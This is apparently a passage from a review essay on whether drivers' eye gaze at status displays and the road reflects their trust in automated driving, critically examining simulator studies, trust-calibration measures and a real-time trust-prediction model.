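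Suppose the lowest part of the road that a driver watches is five degrees above the top line of the cluster, and the border between the two areas is halfway between them. If the tracker's vertical errors are random with a standard deviation of one degree, it misclassifies fewer than 1% of looks at these two places. With a standard deviation of two degrees, it misclassifies about 11%. On these assumptions, the tracker has to be accurate to about one degree. Tang and colleagues calibrated theirs to a mean error below 0.8 degrees, but their drivers sat in front of a desktop monitor. In a car, people move their heads more, and their eyelids partly cover their pupils when they look down.

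A constant error distorts the measured shares more, because most glances are at the road and the misclassified ones mostly shift in one direction. If the tracker reads three degrees too low, and the hypothetical driver spends a tenth of the road time looking at the lowest strip of road, the tracker counts 4.8 seconds of road time as cluster time. The cluster share rises from 10% to 18%, even though the driver looked in the same places. Nkusi and colleagues followed ISO 15007 and checked the calibration before and after every drive, which should reveal a drift of this size.

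More accurate eye tracking doesn't help separate glances at the status from glances at the road when the status appears on the windshield, in line with the road. The display's position can also distort comparisons. In Tang and colleagues' Level 2 condition, drivers monitored the system on a tablet beside the instruments, and 32% of fixation time fell on the instrument area. That share was 7% in their Level 4 condition, where the car needs no supervision, but the status was also moved to the windshield, which surely explains some of the difference.

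### Is gaze a measure of trust?

Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for tasks in which trust shows in behaviour, because it records continuously without interrupting the driver. They would use it to supplement questionnaires and behavioural measures, and only for periods when trust is at stake. They cite a single driving study, by Hergeth and colleagues, for the claim that people who trust automation monitor it less, and one more for the link between monitoring and distrust.

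Their classification is also a little awkward, because they list gaze as a measure of the attitude of trust but describe it as functionally the same as verification (double-checking what the automation does), which they list as behaviour. The second description seems more accurate, and it means that their objections to behavioural measures also apply to gaze. They object that workload and risk influence behaviour too, and that people may verify more when they have too little to do.

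Walker and colleagues are more critical of trust measures. They find that many lack objectivity (different researchers get the same score), reliability (repeated measurements give the same score) and validity (the score reflects trust and not something else). They still suggest combining questionnaires with eye tracking, and call the relationship in Hergeth's study strong. Hergeth co-wrote the paper, so this endorsement is not independent. In a 2024 editorial, Walker and colleagues go further and write that researchers should always use more dynamic measures alongside questionnaires.

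The recent experiment by Tang and colleagues gives little support for using gaze in place of a questionnaire to measure trust. They compared each man's trust score from before the drive with how much his gaze at the instruments, his braking time and his ability to detect hazards changed between Level 4 and Level 2. No correlation was larger than 0.34, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against gaze, because with 30 people a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, and trust may have changed during the drive. A more serious problem is that the three changes were almost unrelated to one another, with correlations of 0.14 at most. If all three reflected the same trust, they should have been correlated, though the sample is too small to settle this.

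### Calibration

Trust scores and gaze measures describe the driver, but calibration compares the driver's trust with what the car can do. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capability. Overtrust can lead people to misuse the system, while too little trust can lead them to leave a good system switched off.

Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with the system's level of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A driver has high functional specificity if she trusts the cruise control but doubts the lane centring, and high temporal specificity if her trust drops when heavy rain obscures the camera's view and returns when the rain stops.

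A driver can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose lane centring copes with 99% of motorway stretches with fresh markings and 61% of stretches through roadworks, while a driver expects 82% and 78%. If both kinds of road are equally common, the true average and her average expectation are both 80%. But she underrates the car by 17 points on the open motorway and overrates it by 17 points in the roadworks, where the error matters more. Her resolution is poor because her trust varies by only 4 points between the two kinds of road, while the car's capability varies by 38.

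This calculation works because both quantities are percentages. A score of 5.7 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire has no equivalent in failures per kilometre, so a researcher can say that trust fell after the car got worse, but not that it fell by the right amount. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, makes the related objection that much research still measures trust with one overall self-report, although calibration depends on capability and changes as people learn.

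Walker and colleagues observe that researchers in practice assess calibration rather than measure it, and they prefer this because an assessment reveals more about how and why people use automation. Their preference is reasonable for clear cases, such as a Level 2 driver who falls asleep. An assessment is less useful to an engineer who has to choose between two displays when drivers slightly overtrust the car with either one.

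The usual alternative is to look at behaviour. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. Total reliance is a poor guide, however, because it mixes good decisions with bad ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about lawyers who use AI, separates them with two rates, namely how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The corresponding error rates for a driver are

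over-reliance = times the driver leaves a wrong system in control / all times the system is wrong

needless intervention = times the driver overrides a right system / all times the system is right.

In the following invented example, two drivers each meet the same 100 situations, and the car handles 90 of them correctly.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the car in control when it is wrong | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
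| Intervenes when it is right | 9 of 90 (10%) | 14 of 90 (16%) |
| Total reliance | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Both drivers rely on the car 85% of the time, but the first catches six of its ten errors and the second catches one. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates into a sensitivity score,

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of needless interventions)

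where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means that the driver intervenes just as often whether the car is right or wrong. The first driver scores 1.53. The second scores −0.27, which means that she intervenes slightly more often when the car is right.

Tang and colleagues applied this method to braking and found a sensitivity of 0.81 in the Level 2 condition and 0.28 in the Level 4 condition. Each man met five real hazards per condition, so his share of hazards caught could take only six values. The problem is worse on real roads, where a good system may go for months without an error the driver could catch.

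The rates still measure reliance rather than trust, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can make the same decision with different levels of trust. Some interventions counted as needless are also sensible, such as taking over to stop for petrol.

### Two drivers with the same cluster share

Ana and Ben both look at the instrument cluster for two seconds every 20 seconds, so each has a cluster share of 10%. Both answer "5" when asked how much they trust the car. On average, lane centring drops out every 40 minutes in Ana's car and every two and a half minutes in Ben's.

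The simple checking model *T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*), with the same invented penalties as before (1 for each look and 3 for each second that a drop-out goes unnoticed), gives a best interval between looks of 40 seconds for Ana and 10 seconds for Ben. Both look every 20 seconds, so Ana checks twice as often as she needs to and Ben half as often. If the display is the only clue, each driver takes an average of 10 seconds to notice a drop-out. Drop-outs therefore go unnoticed for a total of 15 seconds an hour in Ana's car and four minutes an hour in Ben's.

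Ana and Ben have identical gaze and ratings, and only the record of drop-outs suggests that she trusts her car too little and he trusts his too much. That judgement also depends on how harmful an unnoticed drop-out would be. If Ana is driving on a narrow road beside a canal, where an unnoticed drop-out is four times as harmful, the best interval between checks falls to 20 seconds, which is how often she already checks.

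## Simulator studies that compare drivers' reported trust with their gaze

### Less monitoring with more trust

Most of this research starts from a driving-simulator study that found a negative relationship between trust and monitoring. In *Keep your scanners peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) recorded the gaze of 35 people during highly automated driving while they worked on a visually demanding secondary task. People who reported higher trust tended to monitor the automation less often, and increases in trust during the session coincided with decreases in monitoring. The team compared gaze with dispositional, situational and learned trust and found a consistent relationship overall. They concluded that gaze measures trust more directly than other behaviour does, and that with more work cars might use it to infer drivers' trust.

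Applying this result to status displays requires knowing where drivers looked when they monitored "the automation". The phrase could mean the road, the instrument cluster or both, and later researchers have interpreted it differently. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, cite the result as being about watching the road, while Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite it as being about watching the system. The simulator study *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) used Hergeth's gaze measures as its benchmark and counted only looks at the driving scene. Kohn and colleagues define the monitored area most broadly, as wherever the automation's process, task or outcomes appear,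 so looks at the lane-centring symbol and at the lane itself would both count.

Hergeth's result suggests that trusting drivers check less on how the drive is going. It does not show that they look less at the status display, because looks at the display could rise while looks at the road fell by more.

The size of the relationship is also uncertain. For example, if a sample of 35 people gave a correlation of −0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.65 to −0.08, or from a strong relationship to a negligible one.

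Measures of gaze frequency and gaze time can also lead to different conclusions about monitoring. In *Situational Awareness*, drivers in two of three conditions reported more trust than those in the control condition. The share of time that drivers spent looking at the road differed significantly among the conditions, but the rate at which they switched between the road and elsewhere did not. A driver who watches the road for a minute without looking away makes no switches in that time, so a low monitoring frequency doesn't always mean little monitoring.

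### When the car's behaviour changes both

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measured electrodermal activity as well as gaze. Electrodermal activity is how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases when a person is aroused and the sweat glands become more active. Participants who reported higher trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task and had lower electrodermal activity. Gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted reported trust better than either did alone. The study measured monitoring of the road, so its results don't show how trust relates to looks at a status display.

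The master's thesis *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018) used the same two measures. Wang gave one group of participants a simulated car that drove perfectly and another group a car that drove poorly, and asked about their trust after each phase of the drive. Participants trusted the perfect car more, and those with more trust monitored less. Wang also predicted that higher trust would go with lower skin conductance, but concluded only that gaze was a reliable indicator. A J. Wang is also listed second on the 2019 paper, so the two texts may well describe the same experiment.

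A car that drives badly gives people a reason to watch the road, whether or not they have formed an opinion of it. Suppose that trust and monitoring are unrelated within each of two equal groups, but the group with the poor car is two standard deviations lower in trust and two higher in monitoring. Pooling the groups would then produce a correlation of −0.5. Gaze would help to tell the groups apart, but only because trust and gaze both depend on how well the car drives. It would not distinguish a trusting driver from a distrustful one in the same car.

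Trust can also change without a visible change in gaze. In *Real autonomous driving from a passengers perspective* (2019), driving style affected passengers' trust ratings in a simulator but not where they looked. Trust was also less strongly correlated with looking at safety-relevant areas than in recent studies of drivers. Passengers can't intervene, so those who doubt the car have less use for what they see, which may explain the weaker correlations. This is also a reason to be careful with results from simulators in which drivers can't take over.

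### Drivers grouped by their trust

Manchon and colleagues avoided the problem of different cars by giving every driver the same one and selecting drivers who differed in trust. They sent a nine-item trust questionnaire to 90 candidates, used a clustering method to divide them into high-trust and low-trust groups, and invited the 20 most extreme from each group. The 40 drivers then spent about half an hour in a simulated Level 4 car on a motorway at 130 km/h. They could read, text, listen to the radio or play games on a tablet in the centre console, but they could not take over. The car braked hard twice, once for roadworks and once behind a slow lorry.

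The team coded the direction of gaze from video every tenth of a second, using seven areas. For the analysis, however, they combined four of these areas (the road, the mirrors, the dashboard and a strip of the tablet that showed the automation's status) into one category, the "driving environment".

The distrustful drivers spent 43.4% of their time looking at this combined area, compared with 28.3% for the trustful drivers, a difference of about four and a half minutes over half an hour. Manchon and colleagues describe this as time spent monitoring the road and see it as confirming Hergeth's finding. But the number of glances, which is closer to Hergeth's measure, did not differ significantly between the groups.

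Even the difference in time is modest for groups chosen to be far apart in trust. It is about 0.7 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. If viewing times in each group follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen distrustful driver would look at the driving environment longer than a randomly chosen trustful one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Gaze would separate drivers less well in an ordinary sample, where many have moderate trust.

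The questionnaire itself may also explain part of the difference. One item reads, "Rather than monitoring the driving environment, I could focus on other activities confidently." Of the nine items, this one was most closely related to the common factor behind the answers. Drivers who agreed with it had in effect said they would look away, so it isn't surprising that they did. The questionnaire still predicted behaviour, but it partly measured a stated plan to monitor less, which is narrower than trust.

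Gender also complicates the comparison, because 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women and 14 of the 20 trustful drivers were men. In a regression that included both trust group and gender, women were less likely to be looking at the driving environment. If this gender effect is real, the imbalance hid part of the difference between the trust groups. However, the effect did not appear in the team's other analyses or in several earlier studies.

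The changes over time fit less well with the idea that gaze follows trust. On the nine-item questionnaire, which used a scale from 1 to 6, trust rose by 0.77 points among the distrustful drivers and by 0.08 among the trustful ones. Yet both groups glanced at the driving environment less often as the drive went on, in much the same pattern, with most of the change between the first and second ten-minute periods. If growing trust were the main cause, the trustful drivers should have changed much less. The team mention that drivers may have got used to the simulator. The two groups' gains were more alike on a single trust question, so the discrepancy depends partly on how trust is measured.

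In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied drivers who had to keep watch. The 48 drivers, aged 20 to 35 and new to automated cars, did 30 minutes of simulated motorway driving that the team treated as Level 2. Half watched variety shows and half the news, on a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel. Every 20 to 100 seconds, a picture of a pedestrian appeared at one side of the screen, and the driver had to brake within 2.1 seconds. The team split the drivers into two groups at the average score on a 21-item trust questionnaire, so two people with nearly identical scores could end up in opposite groups.

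The eye-tracking analysis used four areas (the video, the front, the left and the right), with no separate area for a status display. High-trust drivers looked at the video significantly longer than low-trust drivers did. They also looked at the front area less, but not significantly so over the whole drive (p = .117). In the first ten minutes, they spent 27% less time looking at it. Zhang and colleagues call that difference significant, although its p-value of .060 is above the usual .05 threshold. The type of video affected time spent looking ahead more clearly than trust did.

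The experiment offers better evidence about readiness. Drivers who looked at the front area for longer detected more of the pedestrians, and their looking time explained about 20% of the variation in accuracy beyond what gender explained. Early in the drive, high-trust drivers were less accurate and slower to brake, but the difference between the trust groups had disappeared by the last ten minutes. Measuring gaze at the road appears to be a better way to predict whether a driver will notice a pedestrian than estimating trust first.

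### More looking at a status tablet

Cai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Hergeth's result. They first reported it in a conference paper, *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract links trust with longer and more frequent looks at in-vehicle displays. A fuller account followed in 2026. Both papers describe 34 participants, the same four driving modes and the same gaze measures, so they appear to report one experiment and should not count as independent support.

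The drivers sat in a real Peugeot 308 in front of a 180-degree screen. The simulated car could drive itself at Level 3, and control passed repeatedly between car and driver on country roads and a motorway. The status display, a 10-inch tablet, showed whether automated driving was available, the road type, the speed limit, events ahead such as roadworks or a traffic jam, and how well the car perceived its surroundings (excellent, medium or poor). The drivers had no secondary task, such as a film or game. Eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze at ten areas, which the team combined into four: the view through the windshield, the tablet, the speedometer and the central mirror.

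After the experiment, each participant rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The team then used regression to predict each gaze measure from trust and from trust squared. They standardised the ratings, so that a value *z* of 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The predicted difference between a given driver and one with average trust is

difference = *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*z*²

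where *b*₁ is the linear coefficient and *b*₂ the squared one. For time spent looking at the tablet during automated driving, *b*₁ is 0.02 (p = .843) and *b*₂ is 0.18 (p = .027). The first row below follows directly. For one standard deviation below the mean, −0.02 + 0.18 = 0.16, and for one above it, 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20.

| Measure for the tablet | Low trust (*z* = −1) | Average trust (*z* = 0) | High trust (*z* = 1) |
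|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time, automated driving | +0.16 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Looking time, handover | −0.40 | 0 | +5.76 |
| Looking time, takeover | +0.18 | 0 | +3.88 |
| Time to first look, automated driving | −0.21 | 0 | −0.23 |

The team log-transformed some of the measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The first row shows a U-shape, with low-trust and high-trust drivers both looking at the tablet longer than those in between. These two groups differed by only 0.04, much less than the standard error of 0.20. The last row shows that both groups also looked at the tablet sooner. Cai and colleagues nevertheless write that looking time increased with trust, and increased faster at higher levels. For automated driving, that description fits only the change from medium to high trust.

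The U-shape is uncertain because squaring the ratings gives extreme ones a great deal of influence, so a few people can produce it. If the average rating were 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2 (invented figures), the most trusting driver could be only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, while someone who answered "1" would be 3.75 below it. Two or three very distrustful drivers who stared at the tablet could then create the curve, and the result would reflect distrust more than trust. A plot of the 34 individual drivers would show whether this happened more clearly than the coefficients do.

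The claim that trust goes with more looking is better supported for handover, where high-trust drivers looked at the tablet much longer than the others. But the tablet also had the button for switching between manual and automated driving. Drivers in the scenario took back control by steering or pressing a pedal, so they probably needed the button mainly to activate the automation. Drivers usually look at a touchscreen button before pressing it, and this look has little to do with checking the automation's status.

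The number of tests is another reason for caution. The three tables of trust results contain 39 regressions with two trust coefficients each, which makes 78 tests. Eight have p-values below .05, and chance alone would produce about four. None is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of .0006, which is .05 divided by the number of tests. In the study's favour, seven of the eight concern the tablet, although only 24 of the 78 tests do, and chance results would be spread more evenly. But looking time, number of looks and time to the first look overlap heavily, so the seven are not separate confirmations.

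A single trust rating at the end also cannot establish whether trust affected gaze or the reverse. Drivers who often read the tablet may have come to trust the car because they better understood why it slowed down for roadworks.

In several places the text of the 2026 paper does not match its tables:

- The text has drivers looking at the tablet longer in automated driving than during handover. In the table, the automated figure is about a fifth of the handover figure.
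- The text also reports more attention to the speedometer in automated driving, whereas the table puts it at about a third of the manual level.
- In the discussion, higher trust reduces attention to the speedometer and the mirror in automated driving, handover and takeover. No trust coefficient for the speedometer is significant in any mode. For the mirror only one is, and it shows that trusting drivers took longer to look there first during automated driving.
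- The discussion also links trust with faster first looks at the tablet during handover and takeover, but neither relationship is significant.

In each case, the tables are more reliable than the conclusions. They also show that time spent looking through the windshield did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, a finding the conclusions obscure. With no secondary task, drivers kept watching the road.

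Cai and colleagues see no contradiction between their result and Hergeth's because they count looking at the tablet as a secondary task. On their view, a trusting driver who looks at it has turned away from monitoring, as Hergeth's drivers did. This classification is hard to defend because the tablet showed the state of the automation and what the car had detected. A driver who reads "medium perception, roadworks ahead" is monitoring the automation by any ordinary definition.

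### Display content, secondary tasks and pooled areas

The five experiments differ in what drivers could look at and in how researchers grouped it.

| Study | Alternative to watching the drive | What counted as monitoring | Result with higher trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hergeth and colleagues | Visually demanding task | "The automation" | Less frequent monitoring |
| Walker and colleagues (2019) | Secondary task | The road | Less monitoring, more attention to the task |
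| Manchon and colleagues | Phone, tablet games, reading, radio | Road, mirrors, dashboard and status strip combined | Less time, but no clear difference in number of glances |
| Zhang and colleagues | Video | The front area | More time on the video, no clear overall difference for the front |
| Cai and colleagues | None | Status tablet, windshield, speedometer and mirror separately | Longer looks at the tablet at both extremes of trust in automated driving |

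Only Cai and colleagues report looks at a status display separately from looks at the road. The studies therefore seem to disagree partly because they address different questions, and the same drivers could in principle produce both results. In the following invented example, two people ride in a Level 3 car with a film playing.

| Share of time | Distrustful driver | Trusting driver |
|---|---|---|
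| Road | 35% | 15% |
| Status display | 5% | 10% |
| Film | 60% | 75% |
| Road and display combined | 40% | 25% |

A researcher who combines gaze at the road and the display finds, as Manchon and colleagues did, that the trusting driver monitors less. A researcher who reports only gaze at the display finds that the trusting driver looks at it twice as much as the distrustful one. If the researcher switches off the film, and both drivers divide the freed time between road and display in the same proportions as before, the display's share of gaze rises to 12.5% for the distrustful driver and 40% for the trusting one. Real drivers would be unlikely to keep to these proportions, but the example shows how much the results depend on the film and on whether gaze at the road and the display is combined.

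A secondary task gives a trusting driver somewhere else to look. Hergeth's drivers had to interrupt a demanding task for every check, so they would check only if they had a reason to. In Cai's simulator, checking interrupted almost nothing. Drivers with nothing else to do could look at the tablet out of doubt, boredom or interest in the next takeover, so trust would make little difference to how much they looked at it.

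The content of the display also matters. Manchon's status strip mainly showed whether the car was in manual mode, ready for automation or already automated. This information hardly changed during a long automated drive, and drivers who could not take over had no use for it. Cai's tablet announced roadworks and traffic jams, and the drive included several takeovers. A driver who believes the tablet has good reason to read it because its warnings help her prepare, but a driver who doubts the car may also read it, looking for signs that the car perceives the road poorly. Both trust and doubt could therefore lead to long looks, which is one possible explanation of the U-shape, though the experiment did not test it.

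A direct test would show the same drivers the same informative tablet, once with a film and once without, and report gaze to the road, the tablet and the film separately. It should measure trust both before and during the drive. If drivers looked at the tablet less as their trust rose, but only when the film was on, the secondary task would be the likely reason for the disagreement. If they looked at it more as their trust rose, with or without the film, the grouping of gaze areas would be the more likely reason.

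### Estimating trust in real time

Some researchers have built computer models that estimate a driver's trust during the drive, so that the car could respond when trust is too high or too low. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model in detail. The researchers recruited 74 students and kept the data of 59 after equipment failures. The students sat at a desktop simulator of a Level 3 car and played Tetris on a touchscreen to their right. They encountered eight hazards, such as a deer or a cyclist crossing the road.

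The team varied drivers' trust by having the car make errors. In the control group, the car requested a takeover correctly every time. In a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in a third, the car missed four hazards. Drivers were prompted every 25 seconds to rate their trust from 0 to 10. Average trust was 8.0 in the control group, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. Because false alarms hardly reduced trust, the team left that group out of the model, leaving 37 drivers.

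For each rating, the model received 17 inputs from the preceding 25 seconds. Twelve described the number, duration and spread of the driver's fixations on the centre, left and right road screens and on the game. Three came from heart rate and two from skin conductance. None described looks at a status display, so the model could not have used such looks even if they were informative.

The team counted ratings of 5 and above, including the neutral midpoint, as trust (1,745 cases) and lower ratings as distrust (484 cases). XGBoost did best of the five algorithms they compared. It builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine-tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had served as the test.

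XGBoost was right in 81.6% of cases. The team emphasise its F1 score of 89.1%, which combines precision (the share of "trust" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of trust cases that the model finds):

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both figures look less impressive when compared with always predicting "trust" regardless of the sensor data. The first column and last row of the table below are derived from the published numbers.

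| | Always "trust" | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 79.6% | 81.6% |
| F1 score | 87.8% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Share of distrust cases recognised | 0% | about 10% | about 31% |

XGBoost was about three percentage points more accurate than always giving the same answer, while the other three algorithms were less accurate than that baseline. However, XGBoost missed more than two-thirds of the moments of distrust, which a car would particularly need to recognise to reassure a nervous driver.

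A fairer test uses equal numbers of trust and distrust cases, so that guessing is right half the time. XGBoost reached 74.8% on this test, which suggests that the sensor data contain some information about trust. It recognised about 70% of the distrust cases and mistook about 20% of the trust cases for distrust. With the original mix of cases, those rates would give about 337 correct reports of distrust and 351 false ones, so a car that acted on every report would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

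Ayoub and colleagues report no test of the model on drivers outside its training data, so it is still unknown whether it works on new drivers. The 37 drivers supplied about 60 ratings each. If cross-validation divides the ratings at random, nearly every driver in the test data also contributed to the training data, and the model can do well by identifying individuals. The most important input was the highest heart rate in each window, and people's heart rates differ widely for reasons unrelated to trust. A model that links a certain heart rate to one trusting driver will predict that driver's other ratings well but may fail on everyone else's. The standard remedy is to train on 36 drivers, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each driver.

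The model's physiological inputs may also mean different things in different studies. More fixations on the centre road screen lowered the model's estimate of trust, in line with Hergeth's finding. But higher skin conductance raised the estimate, while in the 2019 experiment by Walker and colleagues it was associated with lower trust. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the control group may have enjoyed Tetris more. If so, skin conductance reflected excitement about the game, and a driver reading a dull book might have low skin conductance at the same level of trust.

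Ayoub and colleagues propose using their model as a starting point and adapting it to each driver, which could deal with differences in resting heart rate. But adapting it would require data on how much a new owner trusted the car at various moments, and the obvious way to get that data is to ask the owner repeatedly. They developed the model because they considered repeated questions impractical in a real car.

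## Experiments that change what drivers have experienced or been told

Experimenters can learn more about what makes drivers look at the status display by changing how often the car reaches its limits, or what drivers know about it, and recording gaze, trust and takeovers together. Comparing drivers who trust a car with drivers who don't cannot show this, because the two groups differ in other ways. The most extensive experiment of this kind comes from Munich. A shorter experiment in Japan varied only a five-minute briefing, and two other simulator studies followed people as they got used to a new system.

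### Five drives home in Munich

Nkusi and colleagues ran the first of their two experiments from March to May 2024 with 22 drivers, and the second from September to November with 23 others. The cover story was that participants were driving home after a busy day. Each person made the 25-minute city trip five times in a simulated Level 2 car. They could take their hands off the wheel, and had a phone holder and a tablet with videos, a quiz and a radio within reach. Before every drive, the experimenter reminded them that they had to monitor the car and its surroundings.

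In the first experiment, the automation handled every situation until near the end of the last drive. In the second, it reached a system limit five times in every drive. Two left turns and a give-way junction accounted for three of these limits each time, and the other two varied, with examples including heavy rain, a post van in the lane and pulling away from a red light. Four seconds before the automation switched off, a tone sounded and a text box in the instrument cluster displayed an instruction to take over. By the start of the last drive, each driver in the second experiment had received 20 takeover requests, while drivers in the first had received none for system limits.

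In the last drive, all 45 drivers faced the same silent failure. After about 19 minutes, the car approached a construction barricade in its lane, with a crane behind it and a 10 km/h sign 50 metres in front. The car did not brake or change lanes. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barricade.

| Response to the silent failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
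|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 (36%) | 4 (17%) |
| Collided | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |

The second row gives the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its current speed. Nkusi and colleagues treat anything under 1.5 seconds as critical. Their percentages for this row (42% and 27%) are higher than those in the table because they leave out the drivers who had intervened before the sign.

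Drivers who had met limits also reacted sooner to the barricade. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. If one driver were picked at random from each group, the one who had met limits would react first about 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 84%), where 50% would mean no difference. The counts in the table are too small to add much. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of about .17 for late interventions and .19 for critical ones, so neither difference would be convincing by itself.

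Average trust was 3.21 on a five-point scale among drivers who met limits and 3.54 among the others. Drivers who met limits also had a higher cluster share, by a large margin of about 1.1 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. A randomly chosen driver who met limits would have a higher cluster share than a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 78% of the time.

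Both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, so the drivers who encountered limits looked more at the cluster by looking less at the phone, the tablet, the mirrors or something else away from the windshield, not by looking less at the road. A driver monitoring system probably helped keep the total steady, since it warned anyone who looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch or ten seconds out of thirty.

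### Other explanations for the quicker reactions

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that limits calibrate trust and sustain monitoring. They do not test the whole chain these results might suggest, in which limits lower trust, lower trust makes drivers check the cluster, and checking prepares them for a failure.

The trust ratings from before the first drive count against the first link. After a two-minute familiarisation drive, the drivers who were about to encounter limits already reported trust 0.74 standard deviations lower than the other group. The gap was 0.86 before the fifth drive, and the team found no significant change over the series. The limits may have kept trust low, but the groups already differed before the drivers encountered them.

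This can easily happen when researchers recruit two groups half a year apart instead of assigning people to them at random. In the group with limits, 35% drove every day, compared with 14% in the other group, and 35% had taken part in a simulator study before, compared with 64%. People who drive daily may well brake sooner for a building site, regardless of what they have learned from using the automation.

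The higher cluster share has a more direct explanation, because the takeover requests appeared in the cluster. Each drive had five requests of four seconds each, and the cluster showed a three-second confirmation each time the driver switched the automation back on. The requests took up 20 seconds and the confirmations 15, so a driver who read all of them without looking up would have spent 35 seconds, or 2.3% of the drive, on the cluster. Reading these messages therefore accounts for some of the difference between the groups.

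Drivers may also have looked at the display because they expected the next takeover request. The left turns and the give-way junction were the same on every trip, so by the third drive a person could know where the requests would come and glance down just before. The recordings could show whether glances clustered before those junctions, but the team did not analyse gaze by location.

Practice could also have made drivers in the group with limits faster, since they had resumed control within a few seconds at least 20 times before the failure. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of how drivers adapt to the safeguards in partial automation, drivers learned to respond faster to attention reminders over time, even as they spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. The reminders were not takeover requests, so the comparison is loose, but the result means that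 a quick response does not prove a driver was monitoring the road well.

Looking at the cluster also probably did not itself help drivers react, because in a silent failure it only takes up time. If drivers who direct a larger share of their gaze to the cluster do react faster, both behaviors probably reflect something else, such as an expectation that they will sometimes need to intervene.

The most useful test would be whether the individual drivers with the highest cluster share also reacted soonest. Nkusi and colleagues report no such comparison and leave individual differences to future work. A fair test has to correlate the two measures within each group, because the differences between the groups would produce a correlation of about −0.14 across all 45 drivers even if cluster share were unrelated to reaction time within each group. With 22 or 23 people per group, a correlation needs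 a magnitude of about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the test would detect only a strong relationship.

The final drive may also have overestimated how well drivers who had never experienced a system limit would respond in everyday use. Their glances away from the road had been getting longer, but they shortened in the fifth drive, before anything had gone wrong. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that people knew it was their last session and expected a surprise. Car owners have no such hint in everyday driving. Even so, 12 of the 45 drivers collided or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, in a situation that the team considers controllable for an attentive driver.

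### Three briefings in Japan

A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute changed far fewer things than the Munich study, which changed much besides the drivers' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 55 drivers, none of whom had used a Level 2 system, to one of three briefings of about five minutes. The drivers then supervised the same simulated car on a motorway for 15 minutes.

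The basic briefing contained roughly what a manual would: the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must monitor the road and take over after an alert. The capability briefing explained how the system works, including how its front and rear cameras detect vehicles and obstacles and why poor image quality makes the system less accurate. The limitation briefing focused on conditions in which the system stops working, such as rain or fog, and on the driver's duty to step in. The last two overlapped a good deal, since both gave a top speed of 100 km/h and warned that bad weather could delay an alert. The team did not check whether the briefings left people with different messages.

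Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points.

| Briefing | Before the briefing | After the briefing | After a practice drive | After the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (20 drivers) | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Capability (15 drivers) | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Limitation (20 drivers) | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose significantly in the sample as a whole, but neither its level nor its growth differed significantly between the briefings. In all three groups, trust increased most during the practice drive, a few uneventful minutes on a straight road. The people who had just heard about the system's weaknesses had the highest average trust at the end, though this may be chance. The finding fits the view that the sequence and quality of people's experiences shape trust, not the length of use alone. That view appears in TUM's *trust in automated driving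 systems*, a post about an earlier review from the university where the Munich experiments took place.

The last rating is slightly odd because drivers gave it just after an emergency. At the end of the drive, the car in front braked harder than the automation could, and a takeover request sounded and appeared on the display. The team measured the time until the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel firmly enough to switch the automation off.

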